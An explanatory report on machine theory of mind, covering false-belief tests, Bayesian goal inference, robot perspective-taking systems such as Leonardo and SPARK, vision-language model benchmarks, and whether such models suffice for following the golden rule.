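# Machine Theory of Mind: How AI Systems Model Other Agents' Beliefs and Goals, and Whether That Is Enough for the Golden Rule

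## What a model of another mind is, and what the golden rule asks of it

Machine theory of mind is the engineering of systems that infer what another agent sees, believes and wants, and use this to predict what the agent will do next. The other agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Psychologists named the human ability "theory of mind" in 1978, in a paper about a chimpanzee. Roboticists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have since built versions of it that have little in common apart from the task. Some compute lines of sight, some train a neural network on the behaviour of many agents, and some reason backwards from an action to the goals that would explain it. In this report, the observer is the system that builds the model, and the observed agent is the agent it models.

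Most work on machine theory of mind has a practical aim, such as helping a robot work out which tool a person means when it hands them one. The same models also bear on the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". Following the rule requires considering an action from the point of view of the person it affects, so a machine could follow it only if it had some model of that person. What the model would have to contain depends on what theory of mind is and on how one reads the rule.

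### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

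Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a caged man trying to get bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars, sometimes with a box in the way. In the hardest version, the box was full of heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the cement block problem, and Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee sees little point in unloading a box before pushing it. Other tapes showed problems that didn't involve food, such as a man shivering beside a broken heater and a man with an unplugged phonograph.

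Correct choices do not prove that Sarah attributed a purpose to anyone. She might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, or put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do there, which Premack and Woodruff called the empathy view. They proposed to separate empathy from theory of mind by changing the actor. If her choice of photograph depends on who is in the cage, she is modelling that person and not just choosing what she would do herself. A footnote adds a complication that also matters for the golden rule. An animal might ask what it would do in the actor's position, or what it would do if it were, say, a three-year-old child. Premack and Woodruff doubted that anyone could distinguish the second approach from theory of mind, since behaving as a three-year-old requires knowing what a three-year-old knows.

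Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understood the goals, intentions, perception and knowledge of others. But several serious attempts had produced no evidence, at that date, that they understood false beliefs. So an observer can have one part of a theory of mind and lack another.

A false belief is a belief of the observed agent that the observer knows is wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the false-belief test in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used its best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, in 1985. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has watched all this where Sally will look for the marble,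 where it really is, and where it was at first. The last two questions check that the child followed the story. A child who expects Sally to look in the box has answered from their own knowledge instead of Sally's.

The test uses a false belief because when Sally's beliefs are true, an observer can predict her actions by looking at the world, without modelling her mind. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to grasp false beliefs at around three or four, and the ability becomes stable only at five or six. Some researchers claim, based on infants' looking times, that parts of the ability appear much earlier, but others doubt that those results replicate.

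### Theory or simulation

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, sets out the main rival accounts of how people model other minds. According to "theory-theory", children form hypotheses about how beliefs and desires produce behaviour and revise those hypotheses when people behave unexpectedly, somewhat as scientists do. Cuzzolin objects that storing a very large number of theories about other people would be wasteful. According to simulation theory, people use their own reasoning as the model, predicting what others will do by asking how they would behave themselves in the same situation, with the same beliefs and desires. This works to the extent that minds are alike. Other psychologists posit a specialised module in the brain, which would explain why the ability develops so uniformly across cultures.

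The two accounts suggest different programs to an engineer. A theory becomes an explicit model, with variables for beliefs, desires and intentions and rules that connect them to action. A simulation reuses the machine's own decision procedure and feeds it the other agent's situation. This saves work, but the machine still needs the other agent's beliefs and desires as inputs, and without them it falls back on its own. If the empathy view were right, Sarah would be doing something close to this, crediting the man with a purpose but choosing the photograph by what she herself would do. Cuzzolin notes that several researchers want to move beyond choosing between the two accounts. His own principles combine them by saying that a machine with no evidence about others should begin by simulating them with its own reasoning, and that it should keep revising its model with experience.

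### The formal vocabulary

Engineers mostly use the mathematics of decisions over time to put beliefs and desires into numbers. Their usual test bed is a gridworld, a grid of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. A corridor of seven cells is enough to define the terms. A woman stands in the middle cell, with a pot of tea at the left end and a pot of coffee at the right, and a robot watches her.

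Her reward function is a numerical statement of how good each outcome is for her: say +10 for reaching the drink she likes, 0 for the other drink, and −1 for every step. Her policy is the rule by which she acts in each situation, usually a probability for each action. Suppose that in every cell she steps toward the drink she likes with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The robot starts with even odds on tea and coffee, and she steps left. The robot's posterior, meaning the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account, follows from Bayes' rule:

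P(tea | left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

After a second step left it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

All this assumes she knows where the pots are. If someone swaps them while she is away, and from her return to the middle cell onward she sees only her own cell and the ones beside it, her situation becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a formal model of an agent that acts on beliefs because it sees only part of the state of the world. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. Her belief is a probability for each arrangement of the pots, and she revises it as she sees more. If she likes tea and is sure nothing has moved, she will usually walk left, see the coffee pot when she is one cell away from it, and turn around.

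The robot sees only her first step to the left, and what it can infer about her wants from that step depends on what it knows about what she saw. If it ignores her beliefs, it sees her heading for what is now the coffee and puts 90% on coffee. If it has recorded that she missed the swap, it puts 90% on tea. If it gives even odds to whether she saw the swap, the step carries no information, and tea and coffee stay at 50% each.

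Recovering a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues caution that people decide with limited information, thinking ability and time, so a method that treats them as efficient reward-seekers cannot fully recover their mental states. The woman's walk in the corridor also provides evidence only about outcomes she took trouble over. It shows that she prefers tea to coffee, but not how she would feel if someone else drank from her cup.

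### The golden rule and its two readings

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* traces the rule to both Jewish and Chinese tradition; Confucius put his version at the centre of his ethics. A negative form, the "silver rule", forbids doing to others what one would not want them to do to oneself. Moral philosophers have mostly neglected the rule, though R. M. Hare and Harry Gensler are among the few exceptions.

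In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare built an argument on the golden rule that uses role reversal, which means judging one's own proposed act from the position of the person it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes a case in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B simply decides to put A in prison, there may be nothing to say to him. But if B claims that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle that covers every creditor in such a position, including C, and therefore to his own imprisonment, which he is unlikely to accept. The argument holds even if B owes nothing, because the principle still covers the hypothetical case in which he is in A's position. A short online introduction, *Richard M Hare*, makes the same point about a person who condemns someone else for breaking a promise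 but excuses himself in exactly the same situation with the roles reversed. Something has gone wrong in that person's reasoning.

Gensler, who wrote a book defending the rule against the charge that it leads to absurdities, words it more tightly: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." According to *Gensler's Golden Rule*, a philosophy forum post by jorndoe (2022), the formula forbids doing something to another while being unwilling to have it done to oneself in the same situation. It prescribes no particular act, so a person who does this can change either the act or the attitude. Gensler's four steps for using the rule well are to know how the act would affect others, imagine having it done to oneself in the same situation, test the two for consistency, and act accordingly.

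What the golden rule asks depends largely on what "the same situation" includes. On the own-preference reading, the agent asks what it would want in your place with its own tastes. On the other's-preference reading, it asks what it would want in your place if it also had your tastes and needs. Hare's example of the debtors doesn't show the difference, because hardly anyone likes prison, so both readings give the same answer. Jeffrey Wattles's *Golden Rule introduction* expresses the appeal of starting from oneself in the words "I know how I like to be treated". Anyone can start there, and engineers have built learning machines on the own-preference reading.

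The standard objection to the rule is that tastes differ. ACOFP's *Platinum Rule* (2021), a blog post from an association of family physicians, objects that the golden rule assumes others value what we value, which is a poor assumption in a diverse population of patients. The post instead recommends the "platinum rule", which is to treat others as they want to be treated. Hare considered a more extreme form of the problem, a creditor so convinced that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison himself. This man, whom Hare called the fanatic, passes the role-reversal test and locks up A. Hare conceded in 1963 that his argument could not refute the fanatic.

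Most replies to the objection adopt the other's-preference reading. An essay on the site GCGI explains Gensler's formula by having the agent imagine being in the other person's exact place, with that person's likes. Its example is President Kennedy, who asked white Americans to imagine being black and unable to vote or eat in most restaurants, and whether they would be content with that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neater argument, in which the rule corrects itself. Everyone wants others to allow for his tastes rather than impose their own, so if he treats others as he would have them treat him, he will allow for their tastes.

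Hare reached a similar conclusion with a more ambitious argument. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he held that to suppose oneself in another's role is already to give that person's preferences weight as if they were one's own. A fanatic's ideal then counts as one preference among others, weighed by its strength and by how many people share it, and he may not let it override stronger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether imagining oneself as Napoleon, who wanted to win at Waterloo, commits one to wanting his victory. Hare has to answer that one must give Napoleon's wishes some weight, but no more than the wishes of anyone else whose place one might occupy. The result is preference utilitarianism, and critics have doubted that it can be derived from the meanings of "I" and "ought".

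Equal weighing does at least handle a case that is a problem for the platinum rule. A thief wants to keep the stolen goods, and anyone who treats him exactly as he wants will let him. On Hare's view, the owner's wishes count too.

Which preferences count is less settled, and *Moral Thinking* left the question unresolved. People have wishes about things they may never be aware of, such as what their neighbours eat. Taking someone's place includes taking on these wishes if it means adopting all his preferences, but not if it means adopting only those about his own experience.

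The two readings also have different psychological effects. In *Perspective-Taking* (Batson and colleagues, 1997), undergraduates listened to a radio interview. Imagining how the person interviewed felt evoked empathy, while imagining how they themselves would feel evoked both empathy and distress. *As you would have them do unto you*, a later paper by Batson, Lishner and colleagues, tested whether either exercise changes conduct, and found that imagining oneself in the other's place did not do so reliably. In one experiment, participants divided an attractive and an unattractive task between themselves and another person. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make the division fairer, but imagining the other's feelings led more of them to give the other the attractive task outright. In another experiment, participants could keep an arrangement that gave them a great deal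 and the other person nothing, or change it so that both did moderately well. Here, imagining themselves in the other's place did increase moral action.

### Six requirements, and a cup on a table

None of these authors lists what an agent would have to compute in order to follow the golden rule. The following list is this reference's own analysis of their texts. On the other's-preference reading, the agent needs:

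1. What the other perceives. Sally goes to the wrong place because she did not see the marble move.
2. What the other believes, since people act on their beliefs whether or not these are true.
3. What the other aims at, the "purpose" that Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah imputed to the man in the cage.
4. How good or bad each outcome is for the other, including outcomes that the other does nothing to seek or avoid. Hare's preferences and Gensler's "likes" both reach further than anyone's current goals.
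5. Role reversal, the step in which the agent puts itself on the receiving end of its own act and asks whether it would consent.
6. An effect on what the agent does. This is Gensler's last step, and the one that failed when Batson's participants imagined themselves in the other's place and divided the tasks no more fairly.

Suppose a household robot is clearing a table. A woman named Ruth left a half-full cup of tea on it when she went next door to take a phone call. The robot is about to carry the cup to the sink.

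It first has to work out what Ruth can see. If the door is open and the table is in her view, she can object, so her silence is at least weak evidence that she does not mind. If a wall is in the way, her silence is not evidence that she consents. The problem is harder when the two look at the table from different sides. *Towards Embodied Cognition in Robots via Spatially Grounded Synthetic Worlds* (Currie, Migno and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for "the object to the left", which the listener can meet only by working out both viewpoints.

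Ruth also believes that the cup is where she left it. Once the robot has moved it, that belief is false, and she will come back to the table for it, as Sally comes back to the basket. The robot can also infer her aim. If the call is short and the cup is still warm, she probably means to finish the tea, but if the cup has stood there since breakfast, she has probably forgotten it. The robot can treat these as rival hypotheses and compute a posterior over them, much as in the corridor.

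The hardest part is working out what the outcomes are worth to her. Lukewarm tea is a small loss. But suppose the cup belonged to her mother, and the dishwasher will strip its glaze. Ruth has done nothing to protect it, because it has never occurred to her that anyone would wash it, so no record of her movements, however long, would show how much it matters to her. The robot would have to ask her, or know something general about people and the belongings of dead parents. The problem Hare left unresolved also arises here. If the robot breaks the cup and replaces it with an identical one, and Ruth never finds out, her experience is unchanged, but something she cared about is gone.

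The next step is role reversal, where the two readings give different answers. Suppose the robot's reward function gives points for empty surfaces. If the robot imagines itself in Ruth's place but keeps that reward function, it concludes that it would be glad to have the cup cleared away. If it instead takes on Ruth's preferences, it concludes that it would object. Even the right answer does not help Ruth unless the robot's choice depends on it. A robot that correctly predicts her return, her search and her dismay, but takes the cup to the sink anyway, has a good theory of mind and has not followed the golden rule.

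Some philosophers would remove items from this list. Schwitzgebel's *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (2025) contrasts the golden rule with an idea from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Golden-rule thinking extends a person's concern for himself to others, while Mengzi's approach extends the concern people already have for those near them to people further off. In his 2025 blog post on the article, Schwitzgebel allows that imagining oneself in another's shoes is not exactly bad, but he thinks extension is better both as psychology and as ethics. An agent that followed Mengzi's approach could drop role reversal, but it would still need to know what Ruth sees, believes, wants and cares about.

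The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and argues that the rule may not require empathy or role-taking at all. In the small communities where the rule arose, people could comply simply by knowing which ways of returning favours and slights their neighbours approved of. At most, they had to imagine the elders' disapproval. On this account, people who are bad at seeing another's side could still follow the rule, and robots might be able to as well. The encyclopedia also warns against unchecked imagination, because a person can easily reinterpret another's interests to suit himself. Asking the other person is both more accurate and more respectful.

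In Ruth's kitchen, a rule against clearing any cup that still has something in it would protect her tea, even if the robot had no model of Ruth, but it would not protect her mother's cup once Ruth had drunk the tea. According to the encyclopedia, people can extend their conventions to new cases, and no doubt there is a convention about other people's keepsakes. But the robot cannot apply it to this cup until it learns that the cup is a keepsake.

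## Robots that work out what a person can see

A robot can use geometry to work out whether Ruth can see the table from where she stands, without knowing anything else about her. Psychologists call this skill visual perspective taking and divide it into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see a thing. Level 2 is working out how it looks from their viewpoint, or on which side of them it lies. If someone paints a 6 on the floor between two people facing each other, both can see it, but one sees a 9.

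Children learn to judge what another person can see (level 1) before they learn to judge how it looks to that person (level 2), and level 2 remains harder for adults. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* that adults make level 1 judgments quickly, by following the other person's line of sight. Level 2 judgments take effort, because adults must suppress their own view and mentally rotate the scene.

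### From the robot's frame to the person's

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps. The robot detects and locates the person, then estimates which way their head points and, if the camera allows, their eyes. It converts the positions of nearby objects into the person's frame, a coordinate system centred on the person and aligned with the direction they face. It checks whether anything blocks the line from their eyes to each object and adds the result to a record of what they have seen. It then uses this record, for example to interpret a request.

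Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) and a woman is at (4, 0), with distances in metres, and they face each other. One box is at (2, 1), 2 m ahead of the robot and 1 m to its left. A second box is at (2, −1), and a screen running from (3, −0.8) to (3, −0.2) stands between it and the woman.

To get an object's position in her frame, the robot first subtracts her position from the object's, which gives the offsets dx and dy. It then rotates these by her heading θ, the angle between the robot's forward direction and hers:

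ahead = dx · cos θ + dy · sin θ

left = −dx · sin θ + dy · cos θ

She faces the opposite way from the robot, so θ is 180° and the formulas reduce to ahead = −dx and left = −dy. For the first box, dx is −2 and dy is 1, so it lies 2 m ahead of her and 1 m to her right. The second box lies 2 m ahead of her and 1 m to her left. Currie and colleagues describe the same operation in three dimensions, using matrices. They combine the object's pose relative to the camera with the person's pose relative to the camera to get the object's pose relative to the person.

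For level 1, the robot checks the lines of sight. The woman's line to the first box crosses the plane of the screen at y = 0.5, where nothing blocks it. Her line to the second box crosses at y = −0.5, in the middle of the screen. The robot's own line to the second box ends at x = 2, before reaching the screen, so the robot can see both boxes. The woman can see only the first, so she means that one if she says "Pass me the box".

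"Pass me the box on the right" requires level 2, because the box on her right is on the robot's left. Swapping left and right whenever a person faces the robot is a shortcut that works here. But if she turns 90° to her right, the same box is 1 m ahead of her and 2 m to her left. It is now on the left for both her and the robot, so a robot that swapped left and right would look on the wrong side. The full calculation takes the same work at every angle, whereas people slow down as the angle grows.

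Both answers depend on the measurements. If she steps more than 60 cm to either side, the second box comes into view. Her heading matters less for level 1, as long as the boxes stay within her field of view. It matters a great deal for level 2, because the first box is only about 27° off her straight-ahead direction, and an error larger than that in the wrong direction would put it on her other side.

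The meaning of the request also depends on what she saw earlier. If she saw both boxes before somebody put up the screen, she knows about the second one, and "the box" could mean either. So the robot needs a record of where she last saw each object, as well as a test of what she can see now. If someone moves a box while she is out of the room, the robot updates its own record of where the box is but not its record of where she last saw it, and the two then differ. A robot can pass the Sally-Anne task this way. Level 1 perspective-taking is enough, because the robot has to know whether Sally saw the marble move, but not how the marble looked to her.

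### The founding systems

Scassellati (2002), in *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, set out a plan for building these abilities into Cog, a robot torso with a head and arms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He based it on two psychologists' accounts of child development. Alan Leslie held that children explain events by mechanics, agents' goals or agents' beliefs, with a separate mental module for each. Baron-Cohen proposed one module that detects goals in things that move by themselves, one that detects where eyes are looking, one that works out that two people are attending to the same thing, and one that represents beliefs.

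Cog had only the lowest layers of this plan. Its programs looked for saturated colours, motion and skin tones thirty times a second. A face detector then divided each candidate face into 16 regions, compared the brightness of 23 pairs of regions, such as the forehead and the temple, and counted how many pairs differed in the expected way. When the detector found a face, Cog turned its eyes to it and took a close-up of the person's eye with a second, narrow-angle camera. Scassellati was still working on a program to tell living things from objects by how they moved, and he noted that it would mistake a tree in the wind for a living thing.

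He had not yet built gaze following into Cog, which also had no representation of what anyone believed. He planned for gaze following to develop in the order infants acquire it. At six months, babies look to the correct side when an adult looks away. At nine months they follow the adult's line of gaze, but stop at the first eye-catching object on it. At about a year they reach the right object, and at around eighteen months they begin to follow a gaze to places outside their own field of view.

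In *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005) at the US Naval Research Laboratory examined how astronauts on a joint project took one another's perspective. They modelled this skill in a cognitive architecture called Polyscheme and ran it on a robot, which had to work out which of several objects in a cluttered space a person meant. Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the laboratory's general method of studying human teams, modelling the skills that collaboration depends on, and having the robot reason with those models.

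In the group's two studies in *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), people who gave a robot an ambiguous request preferred it either to ask what they meant or to take their perspective and act on it. Asking is often easier to build, but the robot still has to notice that the request is ambiguous. A robot that checks only what the woman can see now will miss the ambiguity if she saw both boxes before the screen went up.

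### Leonardo's two sets of beliefs

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, went on to beliefs and goals. Their robot Leonardo, also built at MIT, ran two copies of the same belief system, the program that groups sensor readings into objects and remembers them. The first copy received everything the robot observed, a set O. The second received only what the person could have observed:

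O′ = { P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1 }

Here V(o) is 1 if the object lies inside a cone in front of the person's head and nothing the robot can detect blocks the view, and P converts the reading into the person's frame. Labeling each of the robot's own beliefs as "visible to the human" would have been simpler, but the second copy has its own memory, so it can hold beliefs that have gone out of date. When someone swapped two snacks while the person was away, the second copy kept the old positions. When the person came back, it was updated to show that the boxes were now closed, but it still had the snacks in the wrong places.

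Leonardo inferred goals by reusing its own abilities, as simulation theory suggests people do. It matched a person's arm movement to one of its own and looked for a task in its repertoire that included that movement. It then filled in the details from the person's beliefs. Suppose a man reaches for the lock on box A, which he believes contains cookies. The robot itself would get cookies by unlocking a box, opening it and taking out what is inside, so it concludes that he wants cookies. If more than one goal fits, it stops at the last unambiguous step. To help him, it adopts his goal but plans with its own, correct beliefs about where the cookies are.

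Breazeal and colleagues tested the system on versions of the Sally-Anne task in which the observer had to help instead of answering a question. An experimenter put cookies in one box and chips in another and locked both. In one version, a person left the room, the experimenter swapped the snacks, and the person came back and tried to unlock one of the boxes. The observer had matching snacks to give away, and had to realise that a person trying to unlock the box that now held chips wanted cookies. In another version, two people tried to unlock the same box, and only one of them had seen the swap.

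Twenty human volunteers did the same tasks without speaking. In the basic false-belief version, 14 handed over the right snack, three helped with gestures, and three handed over the wrong snack. When the partner's beliefs were correct but another person's were not, 13 gave the right snack and four gave the wrong one. Leonardo could not pick up a snack, so it used a control panel to open small boxes of snacks, and it opened the right box in every task. Without the panel, it pointed to the snack's real location, or to the key that would open the right box, whenever the person needed that help.

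The experiment shows that one mechanism, a second belief system with filtered input, is enough to handle several kinds of false belief in a live setting. It does not show that Leonardo was better than people at reading minds. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the participants' headbands and gloves to within a millimetre, while the volunteers had to watch and remember. Several volunteers said they found it hard to keep track of the snacks and of who believed what. The robot also had a small repertoire of tasks, which included the ones it had to recognise, and the paper reports one behaviour per task without a success rate.

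A second experiment tested whether taking a teacher's perspective changes what a learner learns. The teacher put pegs in the holes of all the blocks she could see. A barrier hid a blue block from her but not from the learner, so she left its hole empty. The learner could conclude that the rule was "fill every hole" or "fill every hole except the blue one's". Of 20 people who sat opposite the teacher, six learned the first rule and one the second. Of 21 who saw only pictures of the finished arrangements, one learned the first rule and 12 the second. The two groups differed clearly, although 13 of the 20 who had a teacher settled on some other rule.

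Another task required level 2 perspective taking. The teacher spelled "LiT" in blocks so that it read correctly from her side of the table. Of the 20 people who watched her, 14 rotated the word to read correctly from their own side, while all 21 who saw only a picture copied the word as it looked to them. A simulated Leonardo did the same learning tasks. It chose the rule most popular among people who had a teacher when its perspective taking was on, and the rule most popular among people who had only pictures when it was off.

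### Separate records, and no markers

The robots built by Rachid Alami's group at LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, also keep a separate record for each person, but in the form of explicit statements. *When the robot puts itself in your shoes* (Warnier, Guitton and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that builds a symbolic model of each agent's perspective and reasons about where people believe objects to be. *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities about perspective-taking* (Milliez, Warnier and colleagues, 2014) describes SPARK, the component that produces the statements. SPARK turns the geometry of a scene into facts, such as which object a person is pointing at. The robot keeps one list of facts for itself and one for each person, and adds a fact to a person's list only if it estimates that the person could have perceived it.

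Other programs can read lists like these directly. Ferreira, Milliez and colleagues (2015), in *Users' Belief Awareness in Reinforcement Learning-based Situated Human-Robot Dialogue Management*, fed the robot's record of the user's beliefs into the program that decides what the robot says next. If a man asks for the mug and the robot's record shows he still believes it is on the table, the robot can tell him it is now on the shelf. Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017) combined perspective taking, dialogue and planning in one architecture for household tasks. Their robot also takes into account whether the person can see what it is doing.

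Each of these lists covers what one person believes about the world. To represent what Ruth believes the robot believes, the robot would need a list inside her list, and another for each further level. Exact calculation over nested beliefs soon becomes infeasible, which is the starting point for later work on learned models.

Motion capture was the other obstacle to using such systems outside a laboratory, because people had to wear reflective headbands. *Markerless Perspective Taking for Humanoid Robots in Unconstrained Environments* (Fischer and Demiris, 2016) describes how the humanoid robot iCub can take a person's perspective using a single depth camera mounted above it. The robot learns the layout of its surroundings, recognises the objects in them and estimates where the people around it are looking. The estimates have larger errors without markers, and these errors matter most for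 level 2. At the distance of the boxes in the example, a 10° error in the woman's heading shifts her line of gaze by about 40 cm.

### What people gain from it

Doğan, Gillet and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, had a robot tell people where objects were, as it might when helping someone find parts while assembling furniture. People found the objects faster when the robot described the locations from the listener's viewpoint. The robot then does the mental rotation that the listener would otherwise have to do.

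Most studies measure people's opinions of the robot. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight studies of theory of mind between people and robots. When the robot had some model of the user, people tended to see it as more helpful and more socially competent. In a 2025 experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, they also saw it as more trustworthy. A robot's explanations did not always improve people's understanding or decisions.

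Only two of the eight studies had at least 100 participants. None reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed, or checked whether the robot's explanations matched its internal reasoning. So there is reasonable evidence that people like robots that seem to consider their viewpoint, but much less about how often such robots get the viewpoint right. A robot can earn trust with a plausible sentence about what someone knows, even if it hasn't worked out what they know.

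### Learning to change viewpoint

Leonardo's formula builds O′ by filtering the robot's own observations, so the robot could credit a person with seeing less than the robot saw, but never more. If a woman in the next room is looking at something the robot can't see, O′ will not include it. A learned model can at least estimate what it has not observed and assign probabilities to its estimates.

In *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) have a robot learn a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. To estimate another agent's belief, the robot starts from its own belief, imagines a series of actions the other agent might have taken, and runs the world model forward along them. The paper extends their 2025 work on perspective-shifted world models for robot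 navigation.

Run forward like this, the model need not arrive at the belief the other agent would actually hold, so a second network corrects each step. The mathematics comes from a problem that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in 1931. Given where a cloud of particles starts and ends, and a model of how particles normally move, one looks for the most likely way they got from one to the other. Here the particles are replaced by probabilities over states of the world:

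corrected probability of x′ after x = ordinary probability of x′ after x × ψ(x′) / ψ(x)

The function ψ scores how well each state leads toward the intended final belief. Suppose the ordinary model gives two next states a probability of 0.5 each, and ψ scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Then ψ(x) is the average of the two scores, 0.5, and the corrected probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The second network learns these scores in advance from examples in a single-agent simulation, where the belief an agent would have from another position is available.

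The test was a small gridworld in which one agent had to follow another to an unknown destination, staying close and in view without colliding. Over five training runs, the agent with the corrected model learned faster and scored higher than agents with the uncorrected model or with no information about the other's belief. It also outscored an agent that received the other's true current belief. That agent received no history, whereas the corrected model uses the whole sequence of imagined steps, so the result suggests that context helps, not that an estimated belief is more useful than the true one. The authors call the results preliminary. The agent being followed had a fixed policy, and the method assumes that other agents perceive and act as the robot does.

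### Vision-language models on the two levels

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, could in principle replace the separate steps. A robot would send one a photograph and ask which box the woman means. *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 144 photographs, each showing one LEGO figure and one object. The photographs varied in where the object was, whether the figure faced it, and whether the camera looked from above or from the side. The models answered seven questions about each photograph, including whether the figure could see the object and whether the object was in front of the figure, behind it, or to its left or right.

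| Model | Level 1: does the figure see it? | Level 2: where is it for the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 59.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 54.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.6% | 30.2% |

Random guessing scores 50% on the level 1 question and, judging from the paper's averages, about 32% on the level 2 question. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4o did clearly better than chance on both. Three research assistants answered the questions independently and initially agreed on more than 99% of them. Their answers became the standard for marking the models, so the agreement rate shows how easy people find the questions but is not a separate human score.

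GPT-4o placed the object in the right compass direction from the figure 98.6% of the time, but identified which way the figure faced only 72.9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo only ever answered east or south for the facing direction. In terms of the two boxes, the models mostly got the offsets dx and dy right but often got the heading θ wrong. They also made errors when combining the offsets and heading, so even the right heading did not guarantee the right viewpoint. Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the level 1 question in 39 of the 144 cases by saying that a LEGO figure cannot really see.

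Prunty and colleagues measured how models' errors change with the angle between the person's view and the viewer's. Their images show a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. The models struggled to tell which way the person faced, so the researchers added an arrow to show it. On level 1, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 99% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, 98% when the person faced nearly the opposite way, and a little over 80% in between. The hardest test used two symbols, and the model had to say which one was on the person's left or right and what it looked like to them. On this test, o3, a larger reasoning model, was right 77% of the time at small angles, then 52% and 27% as the angle grew, and 31% when the person faced the opposite way.

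On the simpler level 2 questions, the two reasoning models did best when the viewpoints were the same or opposite, and worst at intermediate angles. Prunty and colleagues suggest that these models rely on the mirror shortcut, swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, and cannot rotate a scene by 60°. Adults in earlier versions of the task were accurate at every angle and only took longer as the angle increased. The researchers tested no human participants themselves, so the comparison with people is indirect.

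Their other test is close to the example with the two boxes. A director stands behind a set of shelves, some of which have closed backs, and asks for an item such as the leftmost book. The model has to ignore any book the director cannot see. o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when no closed shelf held a competing item, and 37% of the time when one did. The figures for o4-mini were 66% and 17%. Text versions of the shelves gave the same pattern, so poor image recognition cannot be the whole explanation. Adults also make mistakes on this task, which comes from a 2003 paper by Keysar, Lin and Barr, *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults*.

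All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do. They are still a reason for caution about the method, because a vision-language model may fail at an angle nobody has tested. The line-of-sight calculation for the woman and the boxes solves all the director's requests, but only if it has the positions, the headings and a map of what is closed, which a vision-language model does not need as input. Currie and colleagues want to combine the two approaches by training vision-language models to output the matrices, which a program can then multiply exactly. So far they have released only a set of training images, each with a single cube whose distance from the camera the model has to estimate.

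### What a computed viewpoint settles

A robot with reliable perspective taking meets the first of the six requirements, knowing what the other person perceives, but only for sight. It also meets part of the second, because many beliefs about where things are come from seeing them there. But Ruth may have heard the cup break, or a neighbour may have told her on the phone that it is in the sink. She may also have looked straight at the table without noticing that anything was missing, because the cone in front of her head contains everything she could have seen, which is usually more than she took in.

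The robot also assumes that Ruth's memory and senses work like its own. Leonardo modelled people's beliefs with the same tracking and storage it used for its own, although volunteers in the same study had trouble remembering where the snacks were. Alcedo and colleagues likewise assume that others perceive as the robot does. If Ruth is colour-blind, a robot of either kind will expect her to know which of two cups is red. This is the own-preference reading's mistake applied to perception, because the robot accounts for her position but not for how her eyesight differs from its own.

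The robot also can't tell from Ruth's viewpoint what she wants or how much the cup matters to her. Leonardo inferred goals with a separate program that needed a ready-made repertoire of tasks, and the robot helped people because its designers had given it the goal of helping. Knowing what Ruth can see isn't enough for a robot to predict how its own action would affect her. For that, it has to simulate the consequences, as Alan Winfield's robots did.

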